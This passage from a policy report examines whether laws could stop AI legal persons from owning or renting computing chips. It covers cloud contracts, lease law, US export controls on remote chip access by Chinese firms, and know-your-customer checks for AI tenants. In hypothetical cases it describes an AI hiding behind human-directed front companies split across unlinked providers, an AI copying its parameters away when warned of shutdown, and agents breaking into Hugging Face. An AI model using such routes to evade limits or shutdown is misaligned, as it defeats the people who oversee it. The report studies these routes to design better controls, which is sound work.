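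In late 2026, though, losing a tenant would not have been so costly. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said he could immediately sell all the company's capacity to waiting buyers, as Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports, and the rental price of older chips had risen by 30% to 50% in a quarter. A provider that threw out a tenant in that market could probably charge the next one more. CoreWeave also has some insurance against a weaker market, because Nvidia must buy its unsold capacity until 2032. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) puts that agreement at $6.3 billion, about a quarter of what the largest customer might have owed. A provider's willingness to act therefore depends on how scarce chips are, which makes it an unreliable basis for a safety rule.

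A provider's dependence on a tenant is a problem only when the tenant is very large. Tenant 2 would pay $137 million over three years, about 0.1% of CoreWeave's backlog of $132.5 billion in September 2026, so a provider of that size would not hesitate to lose Tenant 2.

### Work that the provider cannot read

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that encrypt a program's memory while it runs, so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. The hardware also gives the customer proof of which software is running. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that uses these features to run many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside one protected environment on AMD processors and Nvidia H100s. Omega is designed to hide the agents' code, models and data from a cloud operator that may be hostile.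 In the paper's tests, it performed as well as an unprotected system.

If a tenant used such a system, the provider would be a much weaker verifier. It would not know which model was running and would have only indirect signs of what the model was doing. It would still know how many chips the tenant had, for how long, and how much power they drew. It could also still switch them off, because Bodea and colleagues did not try to protect Omega against an operator that denies service.

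The same technology could help a regulator. Heim and colleagues hope that tenants will use it to prove particular facts about their work, such as which safety tests they ran, without revealing anything else. Omega also keeps a tamper-evident log of what its agents do. Salib and Goldstein's proposed duty to log compute use would need such a record, but a law would have to require the tenant to hand it over.

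### Where a ban could draw the line

A legislature that wants the ban to cover rentals that amount to ownership could set a maximum lease length. A one-year limit would rule out Tenant 2's three-year lease but not Tenant 3's 90-day training run, and Tenant 2 could sign a new contract each year. A ban on exclusive use would go too far, because even a tenant who rents by the hour usually has sole use of its chips while it pays. Under such a ban, AI legal persons could do little more than buy the output of other people's models.

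A ban on physical access would be easier to apply. It would not affect cloud tenants, who never touch the machines, but it would cover an AI that leases a data centre and fills it with leased chips. It would not cover a contract like OpenAI's, which shuts the provider out by agreement rather than physically. To address such contracts, a legislature could require every contract with an AI legal person to preserve the provider's right to suspend the service on stated grounds.

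Existing law can distinguish a lease from a disguised purchase. Under section 1-203 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states have adopted, a "lease" counts as a sale on credit if the tenant can't cancel it and either the term uses up the rest of the goods' economic life or the tenant can keep the goods at the end for a nominal sum. The landlord then has only a lender's claim on the goods, whatever the contract says about title. A ban that adopted this test would treat a non-cancelable five-year chip lease with an option to buy for one dollar as a purchase.

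Accountants use a different test. Under the US standard, known as Topic 842, a contract contains a lease only if the customer controls the use of an identified asset. Many cloud contracts fail at this point, because the provider can swap one machine for another when it suits. A lease then counts as a finance lease, which companies report much like a purchase, if it meets any one of five conditions:

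- ownership passes to the tenant at the end;
- the tenant is reasonably certain to use an option to buy;
- the term covers most of the asset's remaining life (in practice, often 75%);
- the payments are worth nearly all of the asset's value today (often 90%);
- the asset is so specialised that the owner could not use it for anything else afterwards.

Tenant 2's lease gives different results under the two tests. The rent totals $137 million, of which about $26 million covers space and electricity on the assumptions used earlier. The remaining $111 million, paid monthly over three years, is worth about $98 million today at 8% interest. That is more than the $90 million the chips cost, and well above the 90% threshold of $81 million. If the lease is for particular machines, an accountant would probably class it as a finance lease, unless another $19 million or so of the rent pays for staff,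 maintenance and other services. But commercial law would treat the contract as a true lease, because Tenant 2 returns the chips after three years, when they might still sell for as much as 45% of their original price.

The accounting test is also easier to avoid. A two-year lease would cost about $74 million for the chips alone, below the $81 million threshold. Tenant 2 could then renew it, provided that renewal was not reasonably certain from the start. The commercial test suits a ban on ownership better because it depends on who keeps the machines' remaining value, which an owner has and a tenant lacks.

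### What this means for Tenants 1 and 2

The ban stops Tenant 2, the AI business, from reselling chips, which would have brought in at most $41 million, and from pledging them for a loan. It could still borrow against its customers' contracts, as CoreWeave does. It could also gain from rising rents. If it had fixed its rent at $2.60 per chip per hour before a rise of 30% to 50%, it would pay $14 million to $23 million a year less than a new tenant. A clause against subletting would stop it from collecting that difference directly, but it could still serve customers more cheaply than its rivals.

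The ban would do more to limit hoarding. A tenant with long, exclusive reservations could leave chips idle, which would give it some of a large owner's market power until the reservations ran out. But it couldn't rent the chips out at a high price if every provider insisted on the clause in both CoreWeave contracts. Providers include that clause for their own reasons, so a legislature worried about hoarding would have to make it compulsory.

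The off switch raises the opposite problem for Tenant 1, the AI trader, which spends about $180,000 a year on eight chips and has no bargaining power. A provider that can revoke access at will can stop Tenant 1 from running, and Tenant 1 could not then instruct a lawyer. Whether it runs again depends on who still has its parameters. OpenAI's contract commits CoreWeave to a policy of keeping no customer data. That policy protects a company that has its own copies, but it would destroy an AI that had none. Salib and Goldstein wanted to remove this kind of threat, and a ban that pushed AI systems into hourly rentals would bring it back.

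Tenant 2 would be more secure under terms like OpenAI's, if it could get them. The provider could then cut it off only for non-payment or on a lawful order, and the AI would know those conditions in advance. But requiring the provider to give notice would be dangerous with an AI tenant. With even an hour's warning, Tenant 2 could copy its parameters to another provider's machines, where the first provider could not shut it down.

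The contract requires notice only where the law permits it, so a legislature could adopt a better rule. It could let a court order an emergency shutdown that the provider must carry out before telling the tenant, and require the provider to preserve the AI's parameters until the court has heard its side. This rule would work equally well whether a cloud company, a bank or the AI itself owned the chips, as long as the AI did not control the building and the power supply.

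## What happened when the United States restricted chip sales and left renting open?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies since October 2022, but until November 2026 it mostly let them rent the same chips abroad. An AI legal person would be in much the same position under a ban on owning chips that still allowed renting. No country has had to impose such a ban on AI systems, so what Chinese companies did is the closest thing to a test of one.

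### Four years of controls on sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first rule on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, requiring sellers to get a licence to send them to China. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that calculated about as fast as the originals but exchanged data with one another more slowly, which put them just inside the limits. The bureau closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

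The main test since then has been total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 16,000. It does twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and so do some slower ones.

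The 2023 update also covered Chinese buyers outside China. Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply chips to a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, if its parent company is headquartered in China. Some sellers doubted that this requirement still applied after the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan to license chip exports almost everywhere. The bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to the law firm Crowell's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

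The United States also loosened its controls on sales for a time. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, to approved Chinese customers. A month later, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau began reviewing some sales case by case instead of presuming refusal. By 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped the sales.

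### Why renting was not an export

Export law covers goods, software and technology that leave a country or pass to a foreigner. A cloud customer receives none of these, because the chip stays in the provider's rack. The bureau therefore advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, and lawyers relied on that advice for cloud computing generally, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* reports that the bureau had held this view for nearly twenty years, starting more than a decade before the chip controls.

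In 2023, the bureau asked the public about the gap. Heim and Egan argued in response that renting chips gives a government more control than selling them. The bureau then left the gap open for three years.

The size of the gap is now disputed. The bureau says an older rule already required a licence for chips going to a data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than 50% of its compute. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". Even on the bureau's reading, a Chinese company could lawfully rent up to half of the compute in any foreign data centre.

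### Who rented, and how well established each case is

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), through a Chinese intermediary, on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. This is the smallest case but the best documented, because the university's own tender documents leave little doubt about it. At $2.60 per chip per hour, the price used earlier for Tenant 2, the money would pay for 15 chips for a month. It would have paid for fewer at Amazon's list prices, which were several times higher at the time. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted technology or cloud services in this way.

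iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, had been on a US trade blacklist since 2019. It also rented access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from a Washington think tank. The blacklist stopped companies from sending it American goods, but time on a machine was not a good.

The larger cases come from Southeast Asia. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, probably about 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight. The engineers planned to carry the finished model's parameters home. The company had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, and later through a new Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.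 This arrangement combines Tenant 3's plan with Tenant 4's paperwork, but outsiders can't check the story because the Journal did not name the company.

Later in 2025 the Journal reported that an Indonesian telecoms company, Indosat, had bought 32 racks holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million. The chips were intended for INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The evidence for this case is firmer because the Journal named the buyer, the tenant and the quantity. In March 2026 the Journal reported a much larger plan for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani. That report relied on unnamed people and gave only the planned number of chips, so it does not show how many ByteDance used.

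In both the Indonesian case and ByteDance's plan, the landlord acquired chips with a particular tenant in mind, much like the financing company that leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic.

Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In October 2025 the New York Times put its purchases of Nvidia products at about $2 billion, which would be some 45,000 chips at the $45,000 per installed chip assumed earlier. Renting out computing power in this way is lawful, but US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips into China, which would break the controls on sales. Commerce Department agents investigated for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November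 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, according to Lau and colleagues. The listing is an administrative decision, and no court has found that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

The only published figure for the whole market is a forecast from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The companies it covers do not publish what they rent. Singh also relays a social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the companies could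 have rented the chips or obtained them illegally.

Some of this renting would have happened without any controls. ByteDance has a huge number of users outside China and would want machines near them anyway. If the estimate is roughly right, three quarters of China's AI compute comes from sources other than renting, including Chinese-made chips, chips bought before the rules tightened and smuggled chips. The evidence shows that a group barred from buying chips could rent thousands at a time and find new providers when old ones became nervous, but it doesn't show that renting fully replaced buying.

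### The bill in Congress

Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. He argued that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" controls on physical exports. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' access to items already under export control when that access is over the internet or through a cloud service. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22.

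The Senate has not passed the bill, although two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, sponsored a Senate version. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

The main idea of the Remote Access Security Act may become law through another bill. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three, but the AI Overwatch Act is, and it contains provisions against remote access that McCormick supports. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

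### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

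The rule applies to customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It therefore covers a Singapore company owned by a Beijing company, but normally not a London company that employs a Chinese citizen.

A licence is required when a data centre provides such companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips they can use there. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 40,000, so the limit is about 300 of those. INF Tech's cluster would be nearly eight times the threshold, and ByteDance's reported plan about 120 times. Shenzhen University's 15 chips total about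 0.24 million TPP, or 2% of the threshold, so the rule would not affect a purchase of that size.

Operators can't avoid the limit just by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings. The rule counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites on a shared network that pool resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. If a Malaysian operator gave a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total would be 16 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence even though each site provides only 8 million.

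The exporter of the chips must get a licence if it knows how the data centre will use them. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The data centre's operator also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even years after delivery and even if it had no part in importing the chips. Access through an intermediary is also covered, and so is access for a permitted customer that uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

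Before they sell, suppliers must find out whether a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. They must also keep records of the answers and warn the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

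Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will judge applications case by case. One use, commercial recommender systems that rank or suggest products and content for users, is exempt if the parties report it. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because the department sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has its own exception.

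The rule attaches conditions to exported chips, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. A Chinese company could seemingly still rent from a data centre in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act aims to bring some foreign access to machines in the United States under export law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

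### Does the department have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. For years the department's Bureau of Industry and Security held that selling computing time was not an export, re-export or transfer. It also campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute, as WilmerHale observes. The bureau then claimed much of the same power under existing law.

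The department's best answer is that its existing regulations count a change in an item's end use as a transfer within a foreign country, even if the item never moves. When a chip in Malaysia begins serving a Chinese tenant on a large scale, its end use changes, so the department can demand a licence. The rule's drafters call this "a logical extension of existing controls".

This argument is fairly strong for chips sold since 19 November 2026, because their buyers knew the conditions. It is much weaker for an operator that installed its chips years ago and is now supposed to get a licence for a service that the bureau had said was outside its rules. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition those licences would exempt operators from. A court may never settle the matter, because the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging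 federal agencies.

The rule's authorship is also odd. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this before. WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was divided. Who wrote the rule has little bearing on whether it is lawful.

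A legislature that bans AI systems from owning chips could avoid this dispute by stating in the statute whether the ban covers renting. If the statute doesn't address renting, a regulator who later wants to cover it will have to stretch a law about ownership, as the Commerce Department has had to stretch a law about exports.

### Industry and its critics

Lawyers for the industry object mainly to the threshold and to how operators must add up their sites. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice as much without a licence. Morrison Foerster urges companies to raise both points before the public comment period closes on 19 January 2027, and suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve restricted customers from the rest.

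A broader objection is that such controls hurt the country that imposes them. *AI Export Controls*, published by the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, argued that the Remote Access Security Act would probably restrict adversaries but would also limit AI development in the United States. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that selling more chips to China would benefit America. Nvidia has nevertheless announced that its smaller cloud customers abroad must install software that can report where its chips are, according to Eastland.

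Critics on the other side think the government acted late and did too little. The rule came only after a scandal over Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and many members of Congress want a statutory ban rather than a licensing rule. Neither side can point to results yet, because in early December the rule was two weeks old and the 90-day period for existing services had more than two months left.

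### The four tenants at the threshold

Suppose a country copied the rule but applied it to AI legal persons instead of companies from embargoed countries. At 16,000 TPP per H100-class chip, the four tenants compare with the threshold as follows.

| Tenant | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Compared with 12 million | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1, an AI trader | 8 | 0.13 million | 1% | No |
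| Tenant 2, an AI business | 2,000 | 32 million | 2.7 times | Yes |
| Tenant 3, an AI developer | 10,000 | 160 million | 13 times | Yes |
| Tenant 4, a company with human directors | 600 from each of three providers | 28.8 million, or 9.6 million each | 2.4 times in total, 80% each | No, unless the sites are linked |

This is a large improvement on the ownership ban, which all four tenants satisfied. Tenant 1 could keep running, and regulators could question Tenants 2 and 3 before they started.

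The threshold limits how many chips a tenant can use at once, not its total use over time. If Tenant 3 stayed at 750 chips, it could still finish its training run, but in 1,200 days instead of 90. That delay would matter a great deal if the purpose were to stop an AI from building a successor quickly. The rule limits copying much less, because the same 750 chips would run 93 copies of Tenant 1's model.

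The rule doesn't cover Tenant 4 because it adds up compute by data centre, or by group of linked data centres, not by tenant. Three unconnected providers in three countries would each have a customer at 80% of the limit. If the hidden AI used all 1,800 chips for one computation, a regulator might argue that this linked the sites, but the definition describes networks that operators build, and none of the three providers would know about the others.

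Counting by building could also be harsh on small tenants. WilmerHale describes the threshold as covering the combined access of all restricted companies at a data centre. If that is right, 94 AI traders of Tenant 1's size in one building would together pass 12 million TPP, though each uses only about 1% of the limit. The provider would then need a licence to keep serving any of them while the total stayed that high, and might prefer to refuse them all. National Law Review describes the threshold as access for "a company", which suggests a separate count for each. A drafter who copied the rule would have to choose between these readings, and a separate count for each tenant fits the purposes of an ownership ban better.

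### An AI has no headquarters

Most of these rules would carry over to a ban on AI systems owning chips. Their conditions still apply when the chips change hands or are rented through intermediaries, and they depend mostly on who the customer is and how much it rents, so no one has to read the tenant's work. The recommender exemption would not carry over as easily, because a similar exemption for AI tenants, perhaps for those that only run a shop, would depend on what the chips were used for, which providers can't easily verify.

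The test for which customers are restricted would not work for AI systems. A company and its ultimate parent each have a registered address, but an AI's developer, its parameter file and the machines that run it can be in three different countries and change within a day. The test would instead have to be whether the customer is an AI. That might be easier to apply to honest customers, because a state that grants legal status to AI systems could keep a register of them. But an AI with legal status in one country might rent in another that keeps no register, and a list of embargoed countries would not help find it.

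The American rule also works only across borders. The Commerce Department can bind a data centre in Malaysia because its operator wants American chips, now and in the future. An AI legal person renting at home from a domestic provider exports nothing, so its own legislature would need to pass an ordinary law on cloud services. Export controls would still be useful against Tenant 4's arrangement, in which the providers are abroad and beyond the direct reach of the country imposing the ban.

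Finally, the drafters would have to choose between testing for ownership and testing for control. The ultimate-parent test would cover a company in which an AI legal person held most of the shares, but not Tenant 4, whose human owners and directors do what the AI wants. Jones Day describes the restricted class more widely, as including entities that people or companies in the listed countries own or control. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) advises suppliers to look for any direct or indirect control. A control test would cover Tenant 4 on paper, but enforcing it would require someone to discover who was instructing the directors.

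## Can a cloud provider tell who, or what, its customer is?

Tenant 4, the company that rents chips for a hidden AI, passes any check that looks only at the name on the contract. Banks have faced the same problem for decades, because money launderers also open accounts through companies with respectable directors. Governments responded by requiring banks to find out who their customers are and who stands behind them, which is known as know-your-customer (KYC). Researchers and the US government have since proposed similar rules for cloud providers, mainly out of concern about hackers and foreign armies, so a legislature would have to adapt these proposals to restrict AI tenants.

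### How a bank checks its customer

American banks owe these duties mainly under the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1970 and strengthened after the attacks of September 2001. When a bakery company asks for an account, for example, the bank checks its registration papers, then looks for the beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls the company. If a holding company owns 60% of the bakery and one woman owns the holding company, she is a beneficial owner, even if the application doesn't name her. The Treasury's definition, written for companies that must report their owners, covers any individual who directly or indirectly owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it.

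The bank also judges how risky the customer is and monitors the account after it opens. If the bakery starts receiving $2 million a month from abroad, the bank must report this to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that deals with money laundering.

These duties took a long time to work. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers split their money among accounts and days to stay under that figure. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in itself.

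Others hid behind shell companies, which exist only on paper. The United States began requiring companies to report their beneficial owners in January 2024, but FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025. If Tenant 4 were an American company, there might be no official record of who controls it.

### Egan and Heim's scheme for compute

The two researchers who argued that renting chips gives a government more control than selling them also proposed a way to use that control. A provider would leave most customers alone and fully check only those whose total compute reached the level used to train the leading models of the day. The provider could work out each total from the customer's bills. OpenAI's GPT-4, one such model, cost an estimated $50 million to train, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

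For Tenant 3, which rents 10,000 chips to train a successor, the count would reach 2 × 10^25 on the 58th day. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, here days 29 and 47. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. The provider would know much sooner, because a customer that wants thousands of linked chips has to order them in advance and usually negotiates with a sales team.

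The check closely follows the one banks use. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. For each beneficial owner and key manager, it would record a date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It would compare all this with official registers, and ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. After that, it would look for changes, such as usage that resembled training from a customer that had said it would only run a finished model.

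Providers would report to the government only the customers that matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs that include being on a US sanctions or trade blacklist, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than developers of leading models normally use. A customer that could not explain where its money came from might lose its compute.

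Since a provider can't easily verify a customer's stated purpose, Egan and Heim suggest relying on the number of chips, how they are networked and how long the customer uses them, all of which the provider knows from the order.

The paper mentions AI customers only in a footnote, which describes an AI that behaves like a computer worm, seeking compute to copy itself. The footnote recommends that providers verify that anyone who gets compute is a legitimate legal entity. That test is sensible today because no AI system is a legal entity. It would fail in a country that made AI systems legal persons, because a registered AI would pass it.

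### The cloud rule of January 2024

The US government had meanwhile begun a broader effort against hackers, who were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the plan to foreign resellers of American cloud services and to the training of large AI models. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.

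The department published its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. Companies had told the bureau that they collected no standard set of facts about new customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. The proposal would have required providers to verify every foreign customer's identity, keep records, and make their foreign resellers do the same. These identity checks had no minimum size, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme starts at the scale of GPT-4.

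A provider would also have had to report to the department any deal that it knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. The proposal left the technical definition of such a model to the Secretary of Commerce, and Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model.

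The department could also have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or by people in a particular country, if it found a pattern of hacking. It named no country at that stage, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. A provider that ran a good enough anti-abuse programme could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

The proposal lost half of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order, the source of the duties on AI training and foreign resellers. The 2021 order still stands, and the president extended the emergency behind it in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). An online tracker's entry for the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) showed no final rule in February 2026. The tracker may have missed one, but the government's next big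 step, the November 2026 rule on remote access, relied on export law instead. The department could presumably still finish the identity checks for direct customers, but it would need new authority for the rest.

### What changes when the barred customer is an AI

A bank's search for a beneficial owner ends when it reaches a human being, because the definition covers only individuals and the identifying details, such as passports and home addresses, belong to people. If a country let AI legal persons rent compute only within limits, its cloud providers would also have to ask whether an AI controls the account, regardless of who signed for it.

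An honest AI would sign in its own name and appear in any public register, but an AI trying to avoid the limits could have a person sign instead. Ordinary know-your-customer (KYC) checks confirm a claim, such as "I am the director of this company". The provider would also have to confirm that the person making the claim isn't acting for an AI or anyone else, which is much harder to prove.

A provider couldn't identify its customer from signs of AI activity either. Companies commonly let AI agents manage their cloud accounts, start servers and pay invoices, so proof that a program took these actions doesn't show who is in charge.

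A legislature would therefore need to define control. One possible test is whether the humans could switch the AI off, replace it and keep the money. If they could, the AI is their tool, even if they take its advice every day. If the AI alone holds the passwords to the company's funds, or a contract binds the directors to follow its instructions, it would have substantial control under the Treasury's definition if that definition were not limited to individuals. Changing "individual" to "individual or AI" would be easy. A provider could rarely see the facts that determine control, but an investigator with a court order could, and the directors already know them.

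An AI might also try to rent without a company or legal status. In tests the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, AI agents could rent servers on their own but struggled with identity checks. Agents have become much more capable since.

### Registering the agent

One answer is to give every AI agent an identity that a provider can look up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register in which each AI system is a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. Electronic legal instruments would accompany each agent, and software would check them whenever the agent acted. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue that current technical standards for agents can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority.

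Their proposal is a design, and they list testing it in practice among the open questions. It also assumes that somebody is responsible for each AI system. If the law made an AI a legal person, the entry could lead a provider back to the AI itself instead of to a responsible human.

The register would also need a rule for what counts as one agent. Tenant 2, the AI business, might run 250 copies of the same model. A single entry for the whole business would suit a legislature worried about AI wealth. A legislature worried about copying would want an entry for each copy, and one worried about successors would want an entry for each set of parameters.

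Registration would let a cloud provider refuse any AI without a valid entry, but it would be less useful for finding unregistered AIs, which would present themselves as companies. A registered AI could also lend its credentials to another, because a digital credential proves only that the user holds the right key. The hardware proofs used in confidential computing could tie a key to particular software, but only on the machines that the tenant chose to include.

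### Finding the person who answers for it

"Know your agent" is a loose name for checks on software agents modelled on KYC. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, includes it in a framework for financial markets where agents buy services and make payments. Before relying on an agent, the other party needs to know who authorised it and within what limits, and there must be records that let someone reconstruct what it did. In this framework, a human or an institution remains legally responsible. Because an agent may depend on a model from one company and a payment service from another, the check must cover the whole chain as well as confirm that the account holder is real. The chapter is conceptual and reports no trial of such checks.

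The simplest approach for a cloud provider is to require a named human who accepts liability for what the tenant does. This needs no technology for detecting AI, and it gives the human a reason to supervise. But liability deters only people with something to lose, and an AI could pay a person with no assets to sign. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) raised a similar worry about the 2024 proposal, warning that closer checks on foreign customers might lead bad actors to use Americans as fronts or invent American identities, leaving providers with a false sense of security. A rule that treated AI tenants more strictly than human ones would also create demand for human fronts.

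Requiring a human guarantor also conflicts with the reasons for giving AI systems rights. An AI legal person is supposed to be responsible for its own debts. If Tenant 1 needed a human guarantor to rent the chips it runs on, the guarantor could threaten to withdraw, and would have much the same power over Tenant 1 as an owner.

### Tracing an agent through its account

After an agent has caused trouble, investigators can try to trace it from what it did. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that call a language model on a vendor's servers. The vendor can see the account behind such an agent but not what the agent does in the outside world, and the victim sees the agent's behaviour without knowing whose account it is. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify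 OpenAI and ask it to step in.

To trace an agent to an account, an authorised investigator can put a distinctive signal into something the agent will read, then ask the vendor to search a short period of its logs for that signal. A match leads to the session and the account. If the operator isn't trying to hide, a unique reference code in a support message will do. An operator who is hiding might have software reword everything before it reaches the model, which would destroy the code. For those cases, Chocron and colleagues use features such as the particular mix of topic and tone in a telephone call, which the operator can't remove without also removing information the agent needs for its task.

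They tested this on agents that communicate with people, browse the web and carry out cyber operations. They report that exact codes gave near-perfect detection when the operator did not try to evade detection, and that the subtler signals still worked after rewording. They also found that vendors could search their logs quickly enough for large services.

The method does not cover agents whose operators run the model on machines they control, so it misses most of the tenants that matter here. An AI that rents chips to run its own parameters makes no calls to a vendor and leaves no vendor log to search. The cloud provider can't take the vendor's place, since it normally doesn't read what its tenants' models receive. Even where the method works, it identifies only an account. If the account belongs to a company like Tenant 4, somebody still has to find out who controls the company.

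### Following the money

Banks already know a good deal about their customers, so a cloud provider could rely partly on their checks by requiring payment from a regulated bank account in the tenant's own name. Egan and Heim think the information their scheme needs would be easy to get because companies have already given it to their banks.

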